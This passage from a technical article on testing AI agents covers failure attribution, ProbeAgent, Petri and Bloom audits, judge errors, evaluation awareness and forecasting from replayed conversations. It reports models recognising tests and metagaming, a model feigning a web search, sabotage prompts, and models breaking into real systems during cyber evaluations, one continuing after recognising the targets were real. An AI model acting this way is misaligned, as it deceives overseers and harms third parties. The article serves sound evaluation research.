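
ΔU(*e*) = U(τ) − U(τ[*e* → ∅])

which is the result of the original run minus the result of a run without that event. A harmful event has a negative effect. Measuring it requires an environment that can restart from the middle of a run. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose a corrected step and re-executes the task where it can. For browsing tasks, a model predicts the outcome instead, which is weaker evidence.

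These methods show which step mattered in one run. A developer also needs to know whether the agent makes the same error on other tasks, because an error that never recurs may not be worth fixing.

### Testing the explanation on sibling tasks

Huang and colleagues designed ProbeAgent to answer that question. They illustrate it with an agent that must produce a report. The agent computes a total, then stops without saving the file. A language model reads the record and writes an explanation with four parts:

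- the error: the agent doesn't save the report
- the stage: after it has computed the total
- the trigger: the task requires a file
- the correction: write the file.

ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the context, such as the subject, the data, the tools or the file format. If the original task was to analyse a CSV file, a sibling might be to query a database and save the result as JSON. Each sibling must pass the same admission checks as any other probe.

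The same agent attempts each sibling three times, and a language model decides whether the error being explained occurred. Not trying to save counts as the same error, but a wrong total or an unsuccessful attempt to save doesn't, because these errors need different fixes. ProbeAgent counts a sibling once even if the error occurs in several of its runs. It then classifies the explanation by *m*, the number of siblings tested, and ρ, the number in which the error recurred.

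| Classification | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | *m* ≥ 3 and ρ/*m* ≥ 2/3 |
| Weak | *m* ≥ 3 and 0 < ρ/*m* < 2/3 |
| Task-specific | *m* ≥ 3 and ρ = 0 |
| Unverified | *m* < 3 |

If the agent fails to save the file in two of three siblings, ProbeAgent classifies the omission as agent behaviour.

Such a result shows that the error isn't peculiar to one task, but not that the trigger causes it, because every sibling contains the trigger. An agent that skips the last step of any long task, not just when that step is saving a file, would produce the same result. To test the cause, a developer would also need control tasks without the trigger. For the airline, customers in the siblings could insist on various things that the policy forbids, and customers in the controls could make the same requests only once. If the agent gives in only to the insistent customers, insistence is probably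 the cause.

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) includes part of this comparison in its method for navigation agents. A language model examines successful and failed episodes together, proposes a feature that might explain the difference, and writes a function to measure it. The system then tests the feature on all recorded episodes and, if the feature fails the test, has the model propose another. A feature that passes can still be one that correlates with failure without causing it.

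### How often the explained error recurred

ProbeAgent tested 119 of its 239 proposed explanations before the search budget ran out. Of these, 25 had fewer than three tested siblings. Among the other 94, the error recurred in no sibling in 48 cases (about half), recurred weakly in 26, and met the rule for agent behaviour in 20 (about a fifth).

These results are a good reason to distrust even a plausible explanation if it is based on a single failed run. But they don't show that the 48 are "task-specific". The error may depend on the original task, the explanation may be wrong, or the error may be rare enough not to appear in nine runs.

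The effect of rarity can be calculated. Suppose the error occurs independently in a share *p* of runs, and *p* is the same in every sibling. The chance that it appears at least once in three runs of a sibling is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

and the chance that it appears in at least two of three siblings is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. For *p* = 0.3, *q* is 0.657 and the result is about 0.73. The table gives the chance of each classification.

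| Share of runs with the error | Agent behaviour | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 30% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

A sibling counts toward the two-thirds threshold if the error occurs in at least one of its runs, so an error that appears in only 30 percent of runs will usually meet the threshold. An error that appears in 10 percent of runs has an 18 percent chance of meeting it with three runs per sibling and a 45 percent chance with six. Developers therefore can't compare classifications from tests with different numbers of runs per sibling.

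The first row also shows that if the judge wrongly reports the error in 5 percent of runs, an error that never recurs will still be labelled agent behaviour 6 percent of the time.

This calculation leaves out differences between siblings. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. Suppose an error appears in 90 percent of runs on one sibling and never on the other two. The average is again 30 percent, but ProbeAgent would almost always classify the error as weak. Reporting how many times the error occurred on each sibling would give a developer more information than the label alone.

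### Choosing where to look next

A system has to find an agent's failures before it can explain them, and random tests find them slowly. Earlier researchers developed adaptive searches for failures in question-answering models. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to propose topics and write questions about them, drawing on Wikipedia articles or mathematical software that the tested model couldn't access. GPT-4 then received the model's accuracy on each topic and proposed harder ones. The search ran for eight rounds of five topics each.

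On the science questions, the best model's error rate was 48 percent with this feedback and 14 percent without it. Human checkers found errors in about 5 percent of the reference answers. AutoBencher also revealed some unexpected gaps. For example, Google's Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on existing economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production. But a low score on a topic doesn't show why the model is weak there.

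*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, a system that chooses tests by uncertainty instead of difficulty. ACE used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and placed similar ones close together on a map. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the scores of untested capabilities and the uncertainty of each prediction. ACE can then test the capability that would most reduce the total uncertainty. In a trial with OpenAI's o3-mini, this reduced uncertainty faster than always testing the most uncertain capability, although prediction errors fell at a similar rate with both methods.

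ACE assumes that a model scores similarly on similar capabilities. That is reasonable for topics in mathematics, but an agent that doesn't save its output may fail in both accounting and chemistry. A map of what tasks require the agent to do would then be more useful than a map of subjects. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) used a more open search, in which one model invents tasks to reveal another's abilities and failures.

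ProbeAgent's predecessor tests single answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, divide the effort between new topics and close variants of earlier questions. They score each branch of the search as

failure rate + β √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of tests on the parent branch, *n* is the number on this branch, and β controls how strongly the search favours less-tested branches. With β = 1 and *N* = 30, a branch with 12 failures in 20 tests scores 0.60 + 0.41 = 1.01, while one with no failures in two tests scores 0 + 1.30 = 1.30. The search therefore picks the second branch.

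That rule suits questions, which are easy to generate. Each agent test needs a working environment, so a search may build only a few dozen. With so few tests, the bonus for little-tested branches can outweigh the observed failure rate. Huang and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule for ProbeAgent. It explores whichever category has the fewest accepted probes, and when it finds a new kind of failure, it adds three siblings to the queue. After three attempts in a row to build siblings, it must return to exploring.

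The starting tasks still limit what the search can find. ProbeAgent began with 14 tasks from ten benchmarks. The search could use a task only after the agent under test had failed it once. In a breakdown covering 16 agent configurations, variants of just five tasks produced about 94 percent of the failure groups.

### Grouping failures by cause

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of 15 models and seven harnesses in 347 generated environments. They collected 1,244 failures, counting each diagnosed error separately, so one unsuccessful run could contribute several.

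A missing CSV file after a data analysis and a missing JSON file after a database query may have the same cause, but a missing file after an unsuccessful save has a different one. ProbeAgent compares causes by combining each failure's summary and explanation into a short text and turning it into a vector. It subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one, which removes much of what the failure descriptions have in common, and scales the result to length 1. It then measures the similarity of two failures by the inner product of their vectors, linking very similar pairs and keeping dissimilar pairs apart. For pairs in between, a language model compares each failure with its closest neighbours.

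These links can form chains. If failure A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore accepts a group *K* of two or more failures only if

*d*_in(*K*) − *d*_out(*K*) ≥ μ

where *d*_in is the average similarity between members, *d*_out is the highest similarity between any member and any outsider, and μ is a margin that the developer sets. If a group doesn't meet this condition, ProbeAgent cuts its weakest links until it splits. In a test on 961 failures, removing the condition reduced 505 groups to 23, one of which contained 650 failures.

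A language model then writes a description for each group, which must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. The model succeeded for 536 of the 565 groups. One description covers agents that transfer a customer to a human and then omit the required closing steps. Another covers agents that plan a necessary call but never make it, and a third covers agents that keep researching until the run ends without creating the required JSON file. A conventional category such as "incomplete" would combine such failures. That category contained 264 of the 961 failures, and ProbeAgent had divided those 264 among 163 groups.

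Two people checked each of 30 failures against its assigned description and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. On average they accepted 90 percent of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3 percent of the alternatives. With only 30 failures, the true rates could plausibly be about 15 points lower.

In a larger automatic check, Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the withheld failures to group descriptions, then compared each one with a member of the chosen group. The two judgements agreed 88.5 percent of the time. Because this figure excludes failures that matched no description and the same model made both judgements, it measures consistency more than accuracy.

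Both checks show whether a description fits the failures, but not whether it identifies their cause. Many of the groups also rest on little evidence. 361 of the 565 contain a single failure, and only 33 have sibling results that meet the rule for agent behaviour. Most of the 536 descriptions are therefore hypotheses that a developer should test before changing an agent or training it on the supposed weakness.

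### Comparing agents on the same tasks

The number of groups can't be used to rank agents, because each search is guided by the failures of the agent it is testing, so two agents face different tasks. A longer or more productive search also finds more failures. Claude Sonnet 5 had 105 recorded failures with the Terminus 2 harness and none with the Aider harness, but this doesn't show that the model has no weaknesses with Aider. The model also timed out in 46 percent of its runs with Terminus 2, compared with 12 to 13 percent with three other harnesses.

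The number of groups also depends on the margin μ. On the same 1,244 failures, ProbeAgent found 565 groups with μ = 0.02 and 659 with μ = 0.05.

Groups that several configurations share can help locate a fault, however. If a failure persists after the developer changes the harness, the model is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of configurations that differed only in model version or harness. Four of these pairs shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. The evidence about harnesses is limited, though, because only one of the six pairs with different harnesses shared a group when the researchers counted only completed runs.

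To compare failure rates, Huang and colleagues ran the agents on a fixed set of tasks. They excluded siblings, which are tasks ProbeAgent builds to reproduce a particular agent's failure. A pilot had 20 environments, including ten that every agent failed. From the other ten, the researchers chose eight because they separated stronger agents from weaker ones. Only five of these had results for every configuration. For each configuration, the researchers used 6, 6, 4, 1 and 1 attempts in the five environments, or 18 in total.

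With Terminus 2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 failed 4 of the 18 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano failed 17. The 95 percent intervals for their failure rates are roughly 9 to 45 percent and 74 to 99 percent, so the two clearly differ on these tasks. Smaller differences are harder to detect. GLM-5 had 35 groups of failures and its successor GLM-5.2 had 6, but their replay results didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.45). Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had different outcomes in seven matched attempts, with one model doing better in six and the other in one. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13 percent of the time.

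Sixteen of the 18 attempts come from three environments, which weakens the evidence. The failure rates also can't be generalised to other tasks, because the researchers chose these tasks to distinguish between agents. To find out whether a change has helped, a developer should fix a set of probes beforehand and run the old and new versions on it the same number of times. The developer can then search again for failures outside that set.

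## Testing for rare harmful behaviour in simulated settings

The tests so far measure how well an agent does its job, but a developer also needs to know whether the agent will do harm. Suppose a man contacts the airline with his former partner's reservation number, says he is her husband and asks which flight she is taking. If the agent tells him, it may help him find someone who is hiding from him.

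Such a disclosure is harder to test for than a wrongful refund. It may happen only once in thousands of conversations, and the airline can't experiment with real passengers' details. As with refusals, comparing databases is little help, because looking up a reservation doesn't change them. The agent also has several acceptable responses, such as refusing, offering to pass on a message or transferring the caller to a colleague. Even a refusal can disclose something, since "I can't discuss her flight to Lisbon" gives away the destination. A person or a model therefore has to read the conversation to judge whether the agent responded properly.

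### The usual procedure

The approach goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 system in which one language model simulated the tools that an agent called and another judged whether the agent had done something risky. The tools weren't real, so the agent's mistakes harmed nobody.

1. Describe the behaviour, including its limits. The agent must not reveal any detail of a booking to someone who isn't entitled to it. The developer has to decide whether confirming that a booking exists counts, and whether a travel companion is entitled to the details.
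2. Generate scenarios, such as a worried parent, an employer checking on a business trip, or a "husband" who gets angrier with each refusal.
3. Have a language model play the caller and, if the test has no working database, the tools.
4. Run the agent in each scenario.
5. Have a second model, the judge, score each transcript against the description.
6. Have people read some of the transcripts and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

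Some of the callers should be entitled to what they ask for. Otherwise an agent that refuses everybody would get a perfect score.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates most of these steps. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario and what to try. A model called the auditor then writes the tested model's system prompt, plays the user and makes up the tools' responses. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach, or write the start of the tested model's next response. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. It has to quote the relevant passages before summarising them, which made it invent fewer details.

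People still supply the ideas for scenarios, because Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic ones but good at writing variations. The auditor also needed a lot of correction. Early versions stopped after one refusal or kept pressing the model until it complied. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing unprompted, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so those runs tested whether the model followed hints.

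Those tests also show the value of harmless comparison scenarios. The researchers placed models in fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among routine documents. Other versions contained no wrongdoing. In one, a company discharged clean water into the ocean, and the documents said this was safe. Models sometimes tried to report these harmless activities too, though less often, so they were evidently responding partly to the story's structure. Without the harmless versions, their reports of wrongdoing could have been mistaken for sound ethical judgement.

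In the first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each tested model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181. The third version separates the auditor from the tested model so that users can adapt each one. Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI developer would control it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the handover to May 2026.

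### Measuring one behaviour at a time

Petri searches widely for anything worrying. Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a known behaviour occurs and is now part of Petri. Bloom starts from a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts the developer has. One model interprets the description, identifies how the behaviour might arise, and writes detailed scenarios. A model then plays the user and the tools until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

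Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour. One behaviour was sabotage over a long task, and the system prompt told the model to commit it. For example, the model might be told to manage an airline's systems and secretly raise the prices of certain flights. The results therefore show whether a model could and would follow a harmful instruction, but not whether it would sabotage anything unasked. Similarly, an agent that reveals the passenger's flight details because its instructions say to help every caller has a different fault from one that ignores an explicit privacy rule.

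Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on behaviours they had induced themselves. They used system prompts to give models ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid those prompts from the judge. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the originals for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as often as the altered one in the transcripts. This is good evidence that Bloom detects behaviour that a model shows frequently, but it is little evidence about behaviour that appears once in thousands of conversations.

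### Checking the judge

People scored 40 of Bloom's transcripts. Of the models tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second, at 0.75. Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined the judge's instructions using these two models, which probably improved the two models' results.

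With 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts for each, so the correlation can't show that the judge is reliable for any particular behaviour. The airline's developer would need a separate set of labelled conversations about disclosure, including borderline ones such as the refusal that mentions Lisbon.

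Judges can also score some models more leniently than others. In the Petri trial, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models milder scores than the other judges but broadly agreed with them about the other models. Using judges from several companies reduces this bias. The smaller o4-mini mostly gave scores of 1 or 10, and it gave worrying transcripts scores that were too low.

When a behaviour is rare, small errors by the judge matter much more. Suppose the agent discloses a booking in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 90 real disclosures and 999 false ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged conversations contain the behaviour, and the apparent rate is nearly 11 times the true one. People therefore need to read the flagged transcripts before anyone reports a rate. They also need to read a random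 sample of the unflagged transcripts to check for disclosures the judge missed.

### What a rate means when someone searched for the failures

A developer who looks for harmful behaviour chooses scenarios that are likely to produce it. The resulting rate depends on that choice as well as on the agent. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that the agent does harm in scenario *s*, then

rate in the test = Σ_s P_test(*s*) *p*(*s*)

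rate in use = Σ_s P_use(*s*) *p*(*s*)

where P_test and P_use are the shares of each scenario in the test and in real use. The agent can behave identically in both and still have very different rates.

Suppose one in 2,000 real conversations with an airline's agent involves someone who wants another passenger's details, and the agent discloses them in 20 percent of those conversations. In a test made up entirely of such conversations, the disclosure rate would be 20 percent. If the agent never discloses details in other conversations, the rate in real use is one in 10,000, which is still 100 disclosures a year for an airline with a million conversations a year.

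Results also depend on the choice of auditor. When Gupta and colleagues changed only the model that played the user and tools, the gap between the original model and one with an induced quirk of growing enthusiasm fell from about 6 points to 1. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores are largely arbitrary, because they depend on how many of the seeds could provoke the behaviour. Comparing models on the same seeds is more informative, but the results can still change with the settings. In Bloom's tests of whether models favour their own work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always ranked as the least biased of four models, but the order of the other three varied considerably with how much reasoning the evaluating model did.

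Rewinding also makes it harder to estimate how often the agent fails. If the agent has a 5 percent chance of disclosing the flight at a particular point in the conversation, and the auditor replays that point ten times, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The transcript proves that the agent can disclose the flight, but counting it as one failure in one conversation would exaggerate the rate, because a real caller can't rewind.

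A test that finds no cases of a behaviour can only put an upper limit on how often it occurs. If 300 independent runs produce no cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is about 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After *n* such runs, the limit is about 3/*n*. If the judge misses some cases, the limit is higher, for example about 1.2 percent after 300 runs with a judge that catches 80 percent of them.

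The runs must also be independent draws from the set of scenarios. Bloom's diversity setting can produce 50 rollouts from ten scenarios plus four variations of each. If 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent discloses anything, there are effectively only 30 observations and the limit is 9.5 percent. When Gupta and colleagues repeated scenarios, many produced the behaviour nearly always or almost never. The rest varied a lot from run to run.

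The limit applies only to the scenarios from which the developer drew the runs. This can be an advantage if the developer concentrates on dangerous cases. Suppose one in 2,000 real conversations is with a prying caller. If 300 simulated conversations with such callers produced no disclosures, the upper limit on the rate of disclosures to them would be about one in 200,000 real conversations. Reaching the same limit with randomly chosen conversations would take about 600,000. But the calculation assumes that the generated callers resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover an agent that reveals a booking to somebody who never asked for it.

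### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The usual worry is that it behaves better than it would in real use. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of tests for harmful behaviour.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it in three ways for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the work. The table gives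 the results as percentages of transcripts.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Real conversations with a regenerated response | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench, software repair | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |

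The first column measures the model's ability to recognise tests when asked. It could recognise nearly every one, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but while doing the task it may not have considered whether it was being tested. The second column is probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. None of the three shows by itself that the model acted differently. A developer can investigate that by removing signs of the test and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

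Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* distinguishes two kinds of sign that a scenario is a test. Some come from the surroundings, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tools that contradict each other. In Petri's first version, some messages carried dates from 2024, before the end of the tested models' training data. Its simulated users also asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real users and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Other signs come from the task itself, such as a model having unusual authority and a convenient opportunity to misuse it. Removing signs of this second kind may also remove the situation the test is meant to examine.

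To reduce the first kind, Anthropic added a model that checks the auditor's messages for realism and returns unrealistic ones for rewriting before the tested model sees them. It also rewrote many of the seeds with more specific detail. These changes reduced stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47 percent. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took less initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more ordinary material. A lower score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that the model is safer.

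Using real components also makes the tests more realistic. Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code for tests of reward hacking, and had a model compare each transcript with one from real use. The model chose the test transcript as the more realistic one 32.8 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be about 50 percent. Dish, an extension of Petri, goes further by running the tested model inside the coding harness its users have, with the harness's own prompt and tools.

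Anthropic found that in the most extreme scenarios, the task itself had become the main clue that the model was being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and also measures whether they can tell such tests from real use. The airline's test is easier to make convincing, because customers ask about other people's bookings all the time. It needs believable reservations and simulated customers who write like real ones, but no far-fetched plot.

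### Tests built from real conversations

For the second row of the table, Williams and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations instead of invented callers. They took the conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next response. A grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the responses. Because the conversations were a representative sample, the researchers could use the rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release.

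OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least that factor, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, got 7 of the same 13 right.

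For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their method with a simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. On their main statistical measure, the new method was no better. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't. The researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results, but these weren't pure forecasts because they included an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

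The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real service rather than to changes in what users asked. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would still have found it before that model's release, even though nobody had written a test for it.

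Replay is harder when the agent uses tools, because the outside world has changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues tried it on 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent, using a language model to simulate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent once the simulator had the original tool results, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool calls and read-only access to some live services. The airline would similarly need to restore each reservation to its state on the day of the conversation.

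The method regenerates only one response, so it can't show how a caller would have reacted to it. If the old agent refused three times, the new one begins its turn with those refusals already in the conversation, although it might have given in at the first request. Early trials with several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but persistence is exactly what the airline wants to test. (Whether simulated callers persist as real people do is a separate question.)

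The other limit is that very rare behaviour is hard to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. Similarly, the airline could use its records to estimate how often people ask about other passengers' bookings, and generated scenarios to estimate how often the agent complies.

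### Keeping the test away from real systems

If a language model simulates all the tools, the agent has no real system to damage. More realistic tests use working software, so the agent could reach something outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that telling the agent it is in a simulation doesn't prevent this.

Anthropic had been testing its models' ability to break into fictional computer systems, using test environments from an outside company. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April 2026. By the time of its announcement on 30 July,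 Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

In these incidents, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise and attacked them as the task required, which reverses the usual worry that models will mistake nothing and recognise a test as a test. The models differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents don't make a controlled comparison.

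Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a set of 300 runs would have just over a 1 percent chance of containing at least one. Four of the six came from a single test, whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, so the average is a poor estimate of the risk in any one environment.

The developer therefore has to enforce isolation outside the model, with network and account restrictions that hold whatever the agent tries. The precautions Anthropic says it missed include checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs while it runs. Anthropic also thinks that stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have helped. For the airline agent, the test environment should contain invented passengers and no credentials for the live booking system, and its messages should go to a mailbox that can't forward them. Before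 the first run, the developer should try to reach the live system from inside the test and confirm that the attempt fails.

Tests that deliberately give a model internet access carry a similar risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic then changed its containment and monitoring and introduced new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

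In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but its later assessment was less favourable to the models. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that recreates the situation with a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution, to see whether the model stops.

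## Turning an agent's failures into a training curriculum

A developer can see from a confirmed failure what the agent needs to learn, but still has to find tasks that will teach it. If the airline agent gives in to every insistent customer, training it with a hundred more may not help, because under GRPO an agent doesn't learn from tasks it always fails. Training therefore needs a curriculum, a choice and ordering of tasks that changes as the agent improves.

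### Scoring a task by the variance of its rewards

DreamGym, in which an experience model plays the environment, uses the same model to write new training tasks. It bases them on existing tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. To find these, Chen and colleagues score each task by

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ_i (*r*_i − *r̄*)²

where *n* is the number of rollouts, *r*_i is the reward of rollout *i* and *r̄* is the mean reward. They call the score "reward entropy", but it is an ordinary variance. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and a share *p* of the rollouts succeed. The mean is then *p*, each success lies 1 − *p* away from it, and each failure lies *p* away, so

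*V* = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

| Successes in eight rollouts | Score *V* | Average size of the GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.66 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.87 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

If all eight rewards are the same, each equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO has no training signal. In a mixed group, a success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a failure has −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Their average size is 2√*V*, so the training signal rises with the score, but not in proportion. A task with one success in eight attempts gets less than half the top score, but the average size of its advantages is still about two-thirds of the maximum. A developer who trains only on the highest-scoring tasks will therefore leave out tasks with rare successes that would still give GRPO a substantial signal.

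Eight rollouts are also a small sample. An agent with a 10 percent chance of passing a task will fail all eight attempts 43 percent of the time, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that the agent can't pass the task.

PPO doesn't need several rollouts of the same task, so Chen and colleagues suggest grouping similar tasks and calculating the variance within each group. But if the agent always passes half the tasks in a group and always fails the rest, the group gets the top score even though none of its tasks is of intermediate difficulty.

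### Why a broken task can get the top score

Chen and colleagues treat a variance above zero as a sign that a task is feasible but challenging, but a faulty checker can also produce it. Suppose the checker for a cancellation task passes each rollout with 50% probability, regardless of the conversation. With eight rollouts, the task's expected variance is 7/8 × 0.25, or about 0.219, the same as for a sound task that the agent solves half the time.

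The broken task also keeps its high score. As the agent improves, it passes the sound task more often and that task's score falls. The random checker still passes half of the rollouts, so the selection rule keeps choosing the broken task as a basis for new ones. Meanwhile, GRPO reinforces whatever the agent did in the rollouts that passed by chance. Less obvious faults, such as a simulated customer who mentions his insurance in only half of the conversations, have a similar effect.

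Two of the checks that Huang and colleagues use for probes can catch a random checker. The reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. One run of each isn't enough, because a random checker gives both correct verdicts a quarter of the time. With five runs of each, it gives all ten correct verdicts about once in a thousand tries. The developer can also submit the same recorded trajectory several times and confirm that the verdict never changes. These checks won't expose the forgetful customer if the reference solution is a fixed list of tool calls, so somebody also has to review the task and read some failed rollouts.

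DreamGym's synthetic environment has no database to run a reference solution against, so developers who want these checks need an environment written as code.

### Writing variations and limiting their share

DreamGym gives the experience model several high-scoring tasks and has it write variations. In the published prompts that Chen and colleagues used to construct a dataset of variations, a variation on a website task must keep the type of action, such as searching or sorting, and change the target, the filters or the constraints. It should be slightly harder but still solvable. They used a second prompt to pick the most challenging feasible candidate.

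In one example, the original task is to list living-room furniture from most to least expensive. One variation asks for bedroom furniture from least to most expensive, which is different but no harder. Another asks for discounted sofas under $500. The real shop may not have any, but an experience model can generate some, so a task may be feasible in training but impossible on the site.

DreamGym also limits the share of synthetic tasks in each training iteration with a setting, λ. The limit is meant to keep the original tasks well represented while the new ones concentrate on the agent's weaknesses. Without it, synthetic tasks could soon far outnumber the originals. For example, if each iteration adds 50 variations to a pool that began with 100 original tasks, the originals make up only a sixth of the pool after ten iterations. Chen and colleagues don't give the value of λ they used.

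Reusing old tasks takes less work than creating new ones, because nobody has to build or check a new environment. *Role-Agent* (2026) has a language model search the training tasks that the agent failed earlier and select those whose cause of failure resembles its current error. This method can't supply a situation that the old tasks lack.

### What happened without DreamGym's task generator

When Chen and colleagues removed the task generator, the agent's success rate fell from 63.9 to 57.3 percent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 percent on WebArena-Lite. Its performance on WebShop also levelled off sooner than with the generator.

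WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the drop there is from 22 tasks solved to 12. If the two results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time.

The two columns also seem to come from different models, so the drops shouldn't be read as one agent's results on two benchmarks. The table doesn't name the model, but in the main GRPO results, 63.9 is the WebShop score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 13.3 is the WebArena score of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The larger model scored 9.1 on WebArena. The caption describes the figures as averages, but the three models' average on WebArena is 11.7.

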